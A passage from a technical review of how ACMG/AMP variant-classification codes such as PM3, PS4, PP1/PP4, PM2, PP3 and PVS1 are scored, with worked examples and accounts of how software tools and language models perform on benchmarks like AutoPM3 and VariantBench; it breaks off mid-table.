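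Cystinuria, an inherited disease that causes kidney stones, provides an example of PM3 scoring. In *Interpretation of SLC3A1 and SLC7A9 variants in cystinuria patients*, the variant c.1820del in the gene SLC3A1 appears in homozygous patients from four reports. At 0.5 points each, these patients would add up to at least 2 points, enough for strong evidence, but PM3 caps points from homozygous patients at 1. Another patient has c.1820del and a second variant in unknown phase, which adds 0.5. The total of 1.5 gives PM3 at moderate strength.

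The same researchers avoided a circular argument when scoring a patient who had both c.223C>T and c.1318T>C. They counted the patient as evidence for c.1318T>C, which helped classify that variant as likely pathogenic. They then declined to use c.1318T>C as evidence for c.223C>T, because each variant's classification would have depended partly on the other's. A program that scores one variant at a time could easily miss this circularity.

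Some panels have their own scoring tables. *Specifications of the ACMG/AMP variant curation guidelines* gives one for the gene ATM, whose recessive disease is ataxia-telangiectasia. In that table, a patient with a confident diagnosis and two variants confirmed in trans earns 4 points instead of 1, and a patient whose symptoms merely fit the disease earns 2. Combining one panel's points with another's thresholds will give the wrong evidence strength.

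### A worked example with three probands

In this invented example, a curator finds two papers on a missense variant, c.400G>A (p.Gly134Arg), in a gene for a rare recessive kidney disease, and draws up a genotype table. The second variant, c.910del, is known to be pathogenic.

| Proband | Source | Variants found | Parents | Proband points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Case report, 2014 | c.400G>A and c.910del | Not tested | 0.5 |
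| B | Cohort study, 2019, patient 17 | c.400G>A and c.910del | Mother carries c.400G>A, father carries c.910del | 1 |
| C | Cohort study, 2019, patient 31 | c.400G>A on both copies | Each carries one copy | 0.5 |

All three have the disease, and both variants are rare enough. The sum is 2, which gives PM3_Strong, worth 4 points in the classification. If the variant also meets PM2_Supporting and PP3, at 1 point each, the total is 6, and the variant is likely pathogenic with a probability of 0.90.

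Now suppose A and B are the same girl. Her hospital described her in 2014 as a single case, then tested her parents and included her in its cohort five years later. The curator should keep only the better documented entry, B. The PM3 sum falls to 1.5, which gives moderate strength and 2 points. The variant's point total falls to 4, making it a VUS with a 0.68 probability of being pathogenic.

| | Proband points | PM3 strength | Total points | Classification |
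|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B counted separately | 2 | Strong | 6 | Likely pathogenic |
| A and B recognised as one person | 1.5 | Moderate | 4 | Uncertain |

A model could read both papers perfectly and still count the same patient twice, because the overlap shows only when the papers are compared. The same pair of variants, the same hospital and ages that fit all suggest a single patient, but they don't prove it. Some pathogenic variants are so common that unrelated patients often share a genotype, as many people with GJB2 deafness do. If the authors can't be reached, counting the patient once is the cautious choice.

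Counting siblings separately is a similar error within one paper. If patient 31's affected brother had been in the next row, he would have added nothing to PM3, which counts one proband per family, though he might have counted toward PP1. *Whole exome sequencing identified a homozygous novel variant in DOP1A gene* counted one proband in a family with two affected siblings, awarding 0.5 points and PM3_Supporting.

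Databases also contain hidden duplicates. *The clinical spectrum of MECP2 variants in males*, a Turkish study of a gene best known for Rett syndrome, reports that the number of laboratories listing a variant in ClinVar is not the number of patients. Several laboratories may rely on the same published case, and some classify a variant from its sequence without having seen a patient. The researchers read every entry from other laboratories for the variants concerned, accepted only those that described an unrelated affected person, and left out their own submissions.

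### AutoPM3

PM3 accounts for about a quarter of the evidence that ClinGen's curators take from the literature, more than any other code. *AutoPM3* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool built at the University of Hong Kong that reads one paper for one variant and looks for the second variant in each patient.

They also built a dataset, PM3-Bench, from ClinGen's records. They took curators' comments on PM3 that they could trace to a single publication, and extracted the second variants and the number of probands by hand. This gave 1,027 variant–paper pairs, covering 752 variants and 467 papers. They used 195 pairs from open-access papers as the test set and 605 others to train the model further.

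The tool handles tables and text separately, because a patient's genotype is usually in a table:

1. **Names.** The program Mutalyzer generates other names for the variant, such as its effect on the protein.
2. **Tables.** The tool loads the paper's tables into a small database. A language model writes a query that searches for the variant's position, and a filter discards matches that are only part of a statistic, such as "388" inside "0.93884". The tool then collects neighbouring rows with the same patient number, since many papers give each of a patient's variants its own row.
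3. **Text.** The tool cuts the article into passages of 1,500 characters and selects up to five that mention the variant. If it finds too few, it looks for the number alone, or for numbers very close to it, in case the authors used a different reference sequence. A second model reads the selected passages.

Both models are small. For the one that reads text, Li and colleagues took Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and trained it further on ClinGen curators' comments. They compared the tool with PaperQA, a general program for answering questions about papers, and with ordinary retrieval, in which software picks passages by general similarity and gives them to a model. The larger models in these comparisons had 70 and 123 billion parameters.

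To test how well the systems could tell whether a paper contained a variant, the team mixed the 195 real pairs with an equal number of false ones. AutoPM3 was right 86.1% of the time, compared with 77.4% for the next best system, ordinary retrieval with the small Llama model. The larger models rarely reported a variant that was absent, but they missed many that were present.

The gap was much wider for the second variant. AutoPM3 found 72.5% of the in trans variants in the curators' notes, and none of the alternatives reached 30%. Ordinary retrieval with the small Llama model found 9%.

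Li and colleagues added the parts of their tool one at a time to see which mattered. The small model found about 31% of the second variants with the extra names and the better passage search. Querying the tables as a database raised this to about 71%, and the extra training added less than two points. The two larger models passed 50% with the same two additions and gained about 20 more points from the database queries. Much of the alternatives' failure therefore came from how the software presented the paper to them. The models date from 2024, and current ones can take in a whole article with its figures, so the margin is weak evidence of how a newer model would do on the same papers.

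Most of AutoPM3's misses had one of three causes:

- The evidence was only in a figure or a supplementary file, which the tool cannot read. This was a major cause for both tasks.
- The tool mishandled a table, usually when processing the rows it had retrieved.
- The model misread the text. This was the smallest group, and the one that Li and colleagues expect better models to fix.

They worked from structured files, which make tables easy to extract. Several free programs they tried for reading PDFs often dropped table headers or rows.

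AutoPM3 extracts evidence and deliberately leaves users to review the sources and decide whether PM3 applies and at what strength. The 72.5% is therefore not a score for applying the code. To reach a strength, someone must also establish the phase, classify the second variant, count the probands and remove duplicates. The answer key includes the number of probands, but Li and colleagues did not score the tool on it.

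The recall figure also doesn't measure false findings, so it would not fall if the tool named a second variant that the patient did not have. Li and colleagues judged such errors too cumbersome to measure. In a small trial on a BRCA2 variant, the tool correctly identified the second variant in the relevant paper, but it also drew a false finding from a table in one of the nine papers it read. Li and colleagues argue that a user can spot such cases from the tool's summary. A missed variant makes PM3 too weak and a false one makes it too strong, so a laboratory needs to know how often the tool makes each error.

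Even without false findings, 72.5% is low for a code that depends on totals. If PM3_Very Strong rested on four patients, each with a different second variant, and the misses were independent, the tool would find all four only about 28% of the time. But it takes about 74 seconds per pair on one high-end gaming graphics card, while Li and colleagues estimate that a person takes more than an hour. That speed makes it useful for finding rows for a curator to read.

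### PS4: counting cases or comparing them with controls

Under the 2015 framework, PS4 applies when a variant's odds ratio is at least 5 and the result is unlikely to be due to chance. The odds ratio is the odds of carrying the variant among patients divided by the odds among controls. If 12 of 10,000 patients and 4 of 20,000 controls carry a variant, the odds ratio is about 6.

Variants in rare diseases seldom have case-control data, so for PS4 curators count unrelated patients and treat a population database as the control group. ClinGen has not published a general scale for PS4, and the thresholds differ.

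| Rules | Supporting | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK guidelines, 2024 | 1 patient | 2 or more | Case–control data |
| ClinGen's MECP2 rules | 2 patients | 3 or 4 | 5 or more |
| ClinGen's PALB2 rules | – | – | Case–control data only |

Two patients therefore count as moderate evidence under one set of rules and supporting evidence under another. The UK guidelines also require that the variant be absent from gnomAD and, for a single patient, that the illness be rare and specific. Under these guidelines, laboratories count patients with most recessive diseases under PM3 instead.

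The PALB2 panel forbids counting patients. PALB2 variants raise the risk of breast cancer, which is common, and no feature of the tumour reliably separates inherited cases from others, so a list of carriers with breast cancer would prove little. Largely for the same reason, *Specifications of the ACMG/AMP variant curation guidelines* for PALB2 (Richardson, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) also excludes PS2 and PM6 for the gene and PP4 for the dominant disease.

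Case–control data can provide a graded score. In *Integrating enriched case data from national laboratory testing with population-based case-control analyses*, Allen, Rowlands and colleagues (2026) calculated how much more likely the observed counts are if a variant raises risk than if it does not. The logarithm of that ratio, to base 2.08, gives the number of points, which can be added across separate studies. Patients sent for testing are more likely than average to carry a pathogenic variant, so the researchers set a stricter standard for data from diagnostic laboratories. In the UK data, truncating variants in BRCA1 were 4.84 times as common as in unselected patients.

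One study combined data from 325,345 women with breast cancer and 671,006 controls. The researchers had to exclude more than half of the 10,817 rare missense variants in five genes because only one person in a dataset carried them. Of the 4,690 they could score, 927 gained evidence for being pathogenic and 3,242 for being benign. Of 120 variants that ClinVar listed as pathogenic or likely pathogenic, 24 received benign points, and some of those 24 carry a lower risk than is typical for the gene. Even with a study of this size, curators still have to rely on individual case reports for the rarest variants.

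### The PS4 test at Baylor

Murugan's study at Baylor College of Medicine, which produced the variant-finding results described above, gave language models the task of reading those case reports. The slides shown at the US National Academies cover 281 papers on 128 variants in 58 genes, with answers from expert curators. The slides are marked as unpublished, and no journal version appears to have followed by early December 2026.

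The system first used Google's Gemini to summarise each gene's PS4 rules from the ACMG/AMP framework and the panels' specifications. A model then used that summary to search each paper for the variant and count the eligible patients, citing its sources and explaining its reasoning. People reviewed the output and revised the prompts. Murugan compared three large models (OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) with two smaller ones (OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4). Newer models have replaced all five.

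The variant was absent from 13 of the papers, so the test also shows how often a model found something that wasn't there.

| Model | Found the variant, of 268 papers with it | Reported it, of 13 papers without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 263 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 262 | 0 |
| o3 | 262 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 256 | 4 |
| o4-mini | 250 | 0 |

Claude Sonnet 4's four false reports matter more than its 12 misses, because patients with a different variant may then enter the count.

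The three large models agreed with the experts about 85% to 90% of the time, well above the VarLitBench results on the strength of experiments, though the tasks and models differ. Counting has a clearer answer than judging the strength of an experiment, and the Baylor system gave its models the rules for each gene.

A paper on colorectal cancer and the gene MUTYH shows the advantage of giving the model the rules. A supplementary table listed 14 patients with the variant p.Arg274Gln. Thirteen had it on only one copy of the gene, and the other also had a second MUTYH variant. Gemini 2.5 Pro found all 14 but counted none toward PS4, because the disease is recessive and the rules excluded them. Its count matched the experts', and it flagged the case for human review. A simpler program would have reported 14. The patient with two variants might still count toward PM3.

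Murugan groups the models' errors by cause. The models sometimes failed to find the variant, counted relatives as separate probands, linked patients to the wrong illness, or misapplied the rules. They also struggled with long papers and sometimes could not tell whether a paper described new patients or ones already reported.

PS4 adds up patients across papers, so errors in single papers accumulate. If a model is right on 85% to 90% of papers and its errors are independent, it will get all the papers right for 61% to 73% of variants with three papers. Some errors would cancel out or leave the strength unchanged, but others could change it because the count is near a threshold. Murugan also ran each model ten times on ten simple and ten complex papers to measure how much its answers varied, and concluded that such systems need safeguards for reproducibility and human review.

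Asking a model directly for the strength of the evidence skips the count that a reviewer would want to check. The hearing loss tool by Ye and colleagues asks for PS4 strength this way, using a scoring guide written for laboratory experiments.

### PS2 and PM6: new mutations

If a child has a rare disease that runs in neither family, and a variant in the gene for that disease that neither parent carries, the two are unlikely to have occurred together by chance. PS2 applies if tests have confirmed that both parents are the biological parents, and PM6 applies if the curator has to assume they are.

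A new variant is weaker evidence than it may seem when a laboratory sequences all of a patient's genes. According to Durkie and colleagues, nearly everyone has one or two new variants that change a protein. Intellectual disability has hundreds of genetic causes, so finding one of these variants in a plausible gene is not very surprising in an affected child. ClinGen's scale takes this into account.

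| How well the illness fits the gene | Parents confirmed (PS2) | Parents assumed (PM6) |
|---|---|---|
| Highly specific | 2 | 1 |
| Consistent, not highly specific | 1 | 0.5 |
| Consistent, not highly specific, and many genes can cause it | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Not consistent | 0 | 0 |

The curator adds the points for all unrelated probands, and the thresholds are the same as for PM3: 0.5 for supporting, 1 for moderate, 2 for strong and 4 for very strong. One child with a highly specific illness and confirmed parentage is enough for strong evidence. Four children with unexplained intellectual disability and assumed parentage give only moderate evidence.

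Choosing the third row instead of the second halves the points, and curators may not make this choice consistently. *Phenotypic compatibility and specificity in genomic variant classification* points out that the two rows overlap in practice, since an illness with few specific signs usually has many possible genes. ClinGen's RASopathy panel uses three levels instead. *Updated ACMG/AMP specifications for variant interpretation and gene curations* explains that the panel requires a specialist's diagnosis for the highest level and places prenatal cases in the limited category.

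Choosing between PS2 and PM6 often requires reading the methods section, because "de novo" may refer to either case. If the researchers sequenced the exomes (the protein-coding parts of all genes) of the child and both parents together, PS2 applies, because the data would have shown whether either parent was not biological. If they only checked the parents for this one variant, PM6 applies. A specific illness already raises the score under either code, so Durkie and colleagues tell laboratories not to count it again under PP4.

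### PP1, BS4 and PP4: families and specific illnesses

If a dominant variant causes a disease, affected relatives should have it. The older way to score this is to count meioses, using thresholds based on odds. A carrier's child has a one in two chance of inheriting the variant even if it has nothing to do with the disease, so each affected child who has it doubles the odds that the disease is linked to that part of the chromosome. Three such meioses multiply the odds by eight.

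The MYH7 panel's 2018 cut-offs of three, five and seven meioses correspond to odds of roughly 10 to 1, 30 to 1 and 100 to 1 (*Adaptation and validation of the ACMG/AMP variant classification framework*). The panel for the tumour gene DICER1 uses similar numbers, but also asks for at least two families for strong evidence and bars PP1 for variants that are common in the population (*Specifications of the ACMG/AMP Variant Classification Guidelines for Germline DICER1 Variant Curation*).

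However, odds of 8 are worth about 3 points on the points scale, while the MYH7 panel's rule gives only 1. *ClinGen guidance for use of the PP1/BS4 co-segregation and PP4 phenotype specificity* (Biesecker, Byrne and colleagues, 2023) aligned co-segregation scoring with the points scale. It also combined PP1 with PP4, the code for an illness highly specific to one gene.

PP1 and PP4 both concern which stretch of DNA is responsible for a disease, so scoring them as independent evidence would count the same evidence twice. Cystinosis, a recessive disease caused by the gene CTNS alone, is an example. Testing finds two causative variants in about 96% of typical patients, so if a patient has typical cystinosis and two rare CTNS variants, the gene is already almost certain to be the cause. An affected sister will share both variants, but her case adds nothing because the gene was already identified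 from the patient's illness.

The new method starts with the diagnostic yield, which is the share of patients with exactly this illness for whom testing finds the cause in this gene. It treats the yield as the probability that the variant is pathogenic and calculates how many points would give that probability.

| Diagnostic yield | PP4 points |
|---|---|
| 19.1% | 1 |
| 33.0% | 2 |
| 50.6% | 3 |
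| 68.0% | 4 |
| 81.6% or more | 5 (the maximum) |

Relatives add points where more than one gene could be responsible:

| Relative whose genotype fits the disease | Points each |
|---|---|
| Dominant disease | 1 |
| Recessive disease, affected | 2 |
| Recessive disease, unaffected | 0.4 |
| X-linked recessive disease, male | 1 |

The recessive figures come from the same kind of calculation. A sibling has a one in four chance of inheriting the same two copies as the patient, so an affected sibling who has them multiplies the odds that the variant is pathogenic by four, or 2 points. A sibling has a three in four chance of not inheriting both copies, so an unaffected sibling without both raises the odds by only a third, or 0.4 points.

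PP1 and PP4 together can't exceed 5 points, one short of likely pathogenic, because family evidence identifies a stretch of DNA, and the variant under study may only lie near the real cause. For example, researchers presumed that p.Ile148Thr in the cystic fibrosis gene CFTR was pathogenic until they found that a small deletion on the same copy of the gene caused the disease. To score higher, the curator needs evidence about the variant itself, such as an experiment or a software prediction.

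Tuberous sclerosis, a dominant disease that causes growths in many organs, shows how diagnostic yield and co-segregation combine. About 26% of cases come from TSC1 and 69% from TSC2. Suppose a father and his two affected children are tested, and the father has a rare variant in each gene. On diagnostic yield alone, the TSC1 variant gets 1.5 points and the TSC2 variant gets 4. But both children inherited the TSC1 variant and neither inherited the TSC2 variant. That rules out TSC2 in this family and leaves TSC1 as the only known gene, so its yield rises above 95%, which gives 7 points. Two co-segregations add 2 more, and the cap reduces the total to 5.

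The TSC2 variant falls under BS4, which Biesecker and colleagues keep at −4 points. BS4 needs care in recessive disease because, when a patient has two different variants, a relative whose disease status doesn't match their genotype shows that at least one of the variants is harmless, but not which one.

Biesecker and colleagues advise against using PP4 for seizures, abnormal heart rhythms and intellectual disability, and for any gene with a diagnostic yield below about 20%. An enlarged aorta alone does not earn the points that full Marfan syndrome does. When some carriers stay healthy, curators should count only affected relatives. For diseases that often have other causes, such as colon cancer, they need a formal statistical analysis.

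Published patients can also earn PP4 points, but the curator uses only the patient with the most specific illness for PP4 and counts the others toward PS4 or PM3. A family may count toward PP4 or PS4, but not both, although its relatives can still add to PP1. Applying this rule, like finding duplicates, requires comparing papers.

Papers often omit the details that PP4 needs. For Marfan syndrome, *Reassessment of FBN1 variants of uncertain significance using updated ClinGen guidance* says that a curator needs the width of the aorta, adjusted and judged by the patient's age, and a score for other physical signs. A comparison of nine laboratories, cited in *Phenotypic compatibility and specificity in genomic variant classification*, found that they applied PP4 less consistently than any other code.

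### The missing tests

No test published in 2026 appears to measure separately how well language models score family inheritance or new mutations. *Large Language Models for Variant-Centric Functional Evidence Mining* (2026) covers only PS3 and BS3, and Murugan lists PP1 as a next step. The closest evidence is the inheritance score of Microsoft's Evidence Aggregator, described above, which is based on a single label for each person rather than a count across a family tree.

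A good test of PP1 would have to include the family trees and a fair way to mark the answers. ClinGen's software cannot store a joint score for PP1 and PP4, so Biesecker and colleagues suggest that curators split it between the two codes. Five points can become PP1_Strong with PP4_Supporting, or PP4_Strong with PP1_Supporting. If a model chose one split and the curator chose the other, a test that compared codes one by one would mark the model wrong, even though both reached the same total from the same family.

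## Scoring frequency, prediction and loss of function from databases

The experts gathered some of the evidence on p.Arg723Cys without reading papers, by looking up how often the variant occurs in the population (PM2) and running prediction software (PP3). Four more codes work in much the same way. BA1 and BS1 depend on frequency, BP4 on a prediction, and PVS1 on where a damaging change falls in the gene. Ordinary software can apply all six by fetching a number and comparing it with a cut-off. Choosing the cut-off is harder, since it may depend on how common the disease is, which version of the RNA matters, or how the gene causes the disease.

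### Variants too common to cause the disease

The 2015 framework made a frequency above 5% enough to call a variant benign, whatever the other evidence. Ghosh, Harrison and colleagues (2018), in *Updated Recommendation for the Benign Stand Alone ACMG/AMP Criterion*, made this rule, coded BA1, more precise for ClinGen. The frequency must exceed 5% in at least one broad continental population, with at least 2,000 gene copies examined, and the gene and variant must have no BA1 rule of their own. The patient need not come from that population, so a variant with a frequency of 6% in Africa is also benign in an East Asian patient. Populations that descend from few ancestors, such as the Finns, need more care, because chance can make a harmful variant common in them.

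BA1 needs exceptions because some harmful variants are common. Ghosh and colleagues searched ClinVar for variants that at least one submitter called pathogenic and that exceeded 5% in some population. They found 103 and set aside 94, for reasons such as the variant only raising the risk of a common disease or the link between gene and disease being unproven. They classified the other nine without using frequency, four as pathogenic and five as uncertain. One of the four is p.Val37Ile in the deafness gene GJB2, which is on 7.2% of East Asian chromosomes. Another is p.Cys282Tyr in HFE, a cause of the iron-overload disease haemochromatosis, which is on 5.1% of European chromosomes. At that frequency, about 1 European in 380 has the variant on both copies of the gene, but many of these people never fall ill.

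BS1 applies to variants that are less common than this but still more common than the disease allows, so its cut-off must be worked out from facts about the disease. Suppose a dominant disease affects 1 person in 10,000, no single variant causes more than a tenth of cases, and half of all carriers fall ill. Then any one variant causes illness in at most 1 person in 100,000 and is carried by at most 1 in 50,000. Each carrier has one altered copy out of two, so the variant can be on at most 1 chromosome in 100,000, or 0.001%. If only a tenth of carriers fall ill, the limit rises to 0.005%.

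That last input, the share of carriers who fall ill, is often the least certain. In *Exploring penetrance of clinically relevant variants in over 800,000 humans*, Gudmundsson, Singer-Berk and colleagues study version 4 of gnomAD, which covers 807,162 people, and call healthy carriers a major challenge in interpreting variants. Population databases can also include people who are ill. Ghosh and colleagues point out that ExAC left out only people with severe childhood disease, so it may include patients whose illness is mild or starts late.

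### Why rarity counts for little

PM2, the code for variants that are absent from population databases or extremely rare, had moderate strength in 2015. ClinGen lowered it to supporting in 2020. A moderate code has odds of 4.33, so rarity would have to be 4.33 times as common among pathogenic variants as among benign ones. Even if every pathogenic variant were rare, this would require at most 23% of benign variants to be rare. Most benign variants are rare, so moderate strength was too high. Pejaver, Byrne and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Calibration of computational tools for missense variant pathogenicity classification* that only about 4.4% of missense variants in disease genes with a frequency below 1% are pathogenic.

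The change matters most for variants that have little other evidence. A truncating variant with PVS1 and PM2 used to score 10 points, enough to be classified as pathogenic. With PM2_Supporting, it scores 9 and is classified as likely pathogenic.

Panels also differ on how rare a variant must be. The ATM panel's *Specifications of the ACMG/AMP variant curation guidelines* allows a variant to be on up to 0.001% of chromosomes in each population, because not everyone with a harmful ATM variant gets cancer and some healthy carriers will be in the database. A variant above the limit still qualifies if only one person carries it, since a single carrier in a population with 50,000 chromosomes on record already makes 0.002%.

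### Turning a prediction score into a code

Prediction programs estimate whether a missense variant damages a protein. The 2015 framework allowed one supporting code, PP3 or BP4, if several programs agreed. It listed programs without recommending any and set no cut-offs for their scores, so laboratories chose their own programs and often used the developers' default cut-offs.

Pejaver and colleagues tested 13 programs on 11,834 missense variants that ClinVar's submitters had classified, after removing those they could identify as training data for the programs. For each possible score, they calculated the odds from the numbers of pathogenic and benign variants with similar scores. They set the cut-off for each strength of evidence at the score beyond which the odds stayed high enough, with a margin for error. A later set of 9,114 variants confirmed nearly all the score ranges. These are the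 cut-offs for REVEL, which combines the scores of other programs into one number between 0 and 1.

| REVEL score | Code | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.932 or more | PP3_Strong | 4 |
| 0.773 to just under 0.932 | PP3_Moderate | 2 |
| 0.644 to just under 0.773 | PP3_Supporting | 1 |
| Between 0.290 and 0.644 | No code | 0 |
| Above 0.183, up to 0.290 | BP4_Supporting | −1 |
| Above 0.016, up to 0.183 | BP4_Moderate | −2 |
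| Above 0.003, up to 0.016 | BP4_Strong | −4 |
| 0.003 or less | Very strong benign evidence | −8 |

Pejaver and colleagues' recommendations stop at BP4_Strong, although REVEL's lowest scores reached the odds for very strong. The cut-offs are cautious because the group assumed a prior of 4.4% instead of 10%, and so required odds of 33.5 for strong evidence, compared with 18.7 on the points scale.

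The developers' default cut-offs performed poorly. The program CADD has a default cut-off of 20 for damaging variants, but a score of 20 was moderate evidence that a variant is benign. At that cut-off, CADD rated 65% of rare variants in gnomAD as damaging. Two other popular programs, SIFT and PolyPhen-2, also fell short of supporting strength at their defaults, as did every combination of the three. Pejaver and colleagues therefore advise laboratories to use one program for all genes and to choose it before seeing any scores, because a curator who picks the highest score from several programs will overstate the evidence. They also recommended the cap on PP3 and PM1 together, described earlier.

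A cut-off that works on average can be wrong for a particular gene. *Updated ACMG/AMP specifications for variant interpretation and gene curations* keeps the RASopathy panels' simpler rule, in which a REVEL score of 0.7 or more earns PP3 and one of 0.3 or less earns BP4, both only at supporting strength. A score of 0.95 therefore earns 1 point in a RASopathy gene, compared with 4 points under the general rule. The disease mechanism also matters. *REVEL Is Better at Predicting Pathogenicity of Loss-of-Function than Gain-of-Function Variants* reports that REVEL is better at recognising variants that take away a protein's function than those that increase it.

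Some researchers now calculate separate cut-offs for each gene or disease. *Gene- and domain-aware calibration increases the clinical utility of variant effect predictors* describes such a method for REVEL, MutPred2 and AlphaMissense, Google DeepMind's predictor. The team recomputed expert panels' classifications with the new PP3 and BP4 points, leaving all other codes unchanged. *The prevalence of protein misfolding as a mechanism for hereditary deafness* does something similar for deafness but includes the variants used to train REVEL, which may make the program look better than it is.

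Good programs also disagree. Linga, Ibrahim and Al-Dewik (2026), in *Machine Learning Triage of LDLR Variants of Uncertain Significance*, still used Pejaver and colleagues' REVEL cut-offs in August 2026. They set aside 170 of 1,092 uncertain variants in the cholesterol-receptor gene LDLR because REVEL and AlphaMissense gave conflicting predictions.

### One nonsense variant through the PVS1 tree

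PVS1 is worth 8 points, more than any other pathogenic code, so misapplying it can distort a variant's score the most. *Recommendations for interpreting the loss of function PVS1 ACMG/AMP variant criterion* (Abou Tayoun, Pesaran and colleagues, 2018) replaced the code's single strength with a decision tree that can end at any strength from very strong to supporting, or at no code.

The gene RS1 encodes a 224-amino-acid protein that helps hold the layers of the retina together. An invented variant, for example, puts a stop signal at amino acid 100.

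1. Does losing the protein cause the disease? For full strength, ClinGen requires at least strong evidence linking the gene to the disease and at least three loss-of-function variants that are pathogenic without PVS1. More than 10% of the variants linked to the disease must also be of this kind. Where the evidence is weaker, the curator lowers the final strength by one or two levels. RS1 qualifies.
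2. Will the cell destroy the RNA? Cells usually break down RNA that has a stop signal too early, a process called nonsense-mediated decay. RNA tends to escape if the stop is in the last exon or in the last 50 bases of the exon before it. The RS1 panel translated this rule into positions in the protein, given in *Development of RS1-specific ACMG/AMP variant classification criteria with pilot variant curation*. Stops from amino acid 2 to 158 should trigger decay, and 100 is well inside that range.
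3. Is the exon part of the RNA that matters in the body? If the gene's important transcripts include it, the variant receives PVS1 at full strength. If an important transcript leaves it out, the variant receives no code.

With PM2_Supporting the variant has 9 points and is likely pathogenic. A stop nearer the end of the protein would lead down other branches.

| Stop at amino acid | What the curator finds | Code | Points |
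|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | RNA destroyed, exon in the relevant transcript | PVS1 | 8 |
| 200 | RNA survives, role of the lost part unknown, 25 amino acids lost (11%) | PVS1_Strong | 4 |
| 205 | RNA survives, role of the lost part unknown, 20 amino acids lost (9%) | PVS1_Moderate | 2 |
| 205 | RNA survives, lost part known to be critical | PVS1_Strong | 4 |

The two rows for position 205 differ only in what the curator knows about the protein. The RS1 panel counts almost the entire protein as critical, so the last row applies and the length of the lost piece does not matter. Abou Tayoun and colleagues chose the 10% limit by consensus and acknowledged that it needed supporting data.

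Seven ClinGen disease groups tried the decision tree on 56 variants in ten genes. They agreed with its result for 50 variants and differed on the other six because of disease-specific rules.

The PVS1 decision tree is easy to program because most of its branches need only exon boundaries, a length or a frequency. *AMCG Sequence Variant Details*, part of the documentation for the open-source program auto-acmg, presents the tree as a nested list of conditions. Copying a tree can still introduce errors. For a duplicated piece of a gene whose position in the genome is only presumed, the list gives PVS1 at full strength, whereas Abou Tayoun and colleagues lower it to strong, a difference of 4 points. The program also does not yet include the expert panels' specifications.

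Three kinds of knowledge remain hard to program. The first is whether losing the gene's function causes the disease. MYH7 variants cause disease by altering the heart's motor protein, so PVS1 does not apply to a nonsense variant there. The second is which transcript is relevant, since it may differ from the one the software uses. *Correcting PVS1 overestimation* (2026) describes four prenatal cases in which laboratories gave PVS1 too much weight even though a "rescue" transcript could avoid the damage. The third is whether a gene can tolerate a change that appears to disable it. The general PVS1 decision tree allows up to moderate strength when a variant destroys a gene's start signal, but the panel for DICER1 rules out PVS1 for such variants because the protein has three other possible start points nearby and several people with these variants had no sign of the disease (*Specifications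 of the ACMG/AMP Variant Classification Guidelines for Germline DICER1 Variant Curation*).

### How well rule-based programs do

*Comprehensive evaluation of ACMG/AMP-based variant classification tools* (Ghasemnejad, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found 22 programs that automate the framework. Eight were offline or failed to run, and others were paid, covered only certain diseases or could not read standard variant files. It tested the remaining four (Franklin, InterVar, TAPES and GeneBe) and added LIRICAL, which ranks genes by how well a patient's symptoms fit the diseases they cause.

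The test used the variant files of 151 patients with Mendelian diseases. Two clinical geneticists had independently evaluated each file under the ACMG/AMP guidelines, and the team measured how high each program ranked the gene responsible for the disease.

| Program | Uses the patient's symptoms | Right gene ranked first | In the top 10 | In the first 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franklin | Yes | 44% | 62% | 72% |
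| LIRICAL | Yes | 39% | 68% | 75% |
| GeneBe | No | 2% | 19% | 27% |
| InterVar | No | 8% | 13% | 21% |
| TAPES | No | 8% | 13% | 13% |

These figures measure how well a program finds a patient's diagnosis, not how well it classifies variants. A program could classify every variant correctly and still rank a carrier variant that is harmless to the patient above the one that caused the illness. The researchers ranked the output of the four guideline-based programs by the five classes, which cannot separate two pathogenic variants. They conclude that patients' symptoms should count for more, and the results support that for diagnosis.

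Ghasemnejad and colleagues list the codes each program applies, but did not measure accuracy for each code. All four programs cover BA1, PM2, PP3, BP4 and PVS1. None covers PM3, PP1 or BS4, which depend on data from patients and families. All four still include the withdrawn codes PP5 and BP6. According to *REEV*, InterVar also relies on older frequency data, including ExAC.

The best evidence on accuracy by code comes from *Automating ACMG variant classifications with BIAS-2015 v2.1.1*. BIAS-2015 is the rule-based program that sets the strength of PS3 by counting papers. Its developers ran it and InterVar on 8,703 variants from ClinGen's Evidence Repository and compared the results with the expert panels' codes.

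| | BIAS-2015 | InterVar |
|---|---|---|
| Pathogenic or likely pathogenic variants recognised | 74% | 64% |
| Benign or likely benign variants recognised | 80% | 54% |
| Uncertain variants recognised | 73% | 76% |
| F1 for PVS1, PM2, PP3, PM4, BP3 and BP7 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.5 |
| F1 for BS1, PS1, PS4 and BP1 | Below 0.15 | Below 0.15 |

The low score for BS1 is the most informative, because BS1 and PM2 use the same frequency data. BIAS-2015 adjusts its cut-offs according to how well a gene tolerates damaging variants in the general population. Panels calculate theirs from the disease's prevalence and penetrance, which BIAS-2015 has no data on.

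The overall figures are probably too high because the developers tuned their cut-offs on the same repository they used for the test. The program also treats an expert panel's ClinVar entry as enough on its own to call a variant pathogenic, and every test variant came from an expert panel. The developers reply that PP5 and BP6 applied to only 2,000 to 3,000 of the variants, but that is still a quarter to a third of the test variants.

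### VariantBench: language models given the numbers

If a program can apply a code using only the right number and cut-off, a language model should be able to as well. *VariantBench* (Basharat, Plotkin and colleagues, 2025), from the student research workshop of the IJCNLP-AACL language-technology conference, tested this on 100 missense variants and five codes (PM2, PP3, PS1, BS1 and BA1). Unlike CGBench, it does not require models to read published papers. Two other benchmarks share its name.

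The team sampled 20 variants from each of the five classes and wrote a program to produce the answers. Each model received the variant's name, its highest frequency in any population and the raw scores of several prediction programs. It had to mark each code true or false, choose a class and give a short reason. The code PS1 applies when a known pathogenic variant causes the same amino acid change. In one version of the test the models had to know whether PS1 applied, and in the other the prompt included the answer as "yes" or "no". The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, all since superseded.

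| Code | Gemini 2.5 Flash (F1) | GPT-4o (F1) | Claude 3 Opus (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA1 | 0.97–0.98 | 0.97–0.98 | 0.02 |
| PM2 | 0.92–0.93 | 0.92–0.93 | 0.77 |
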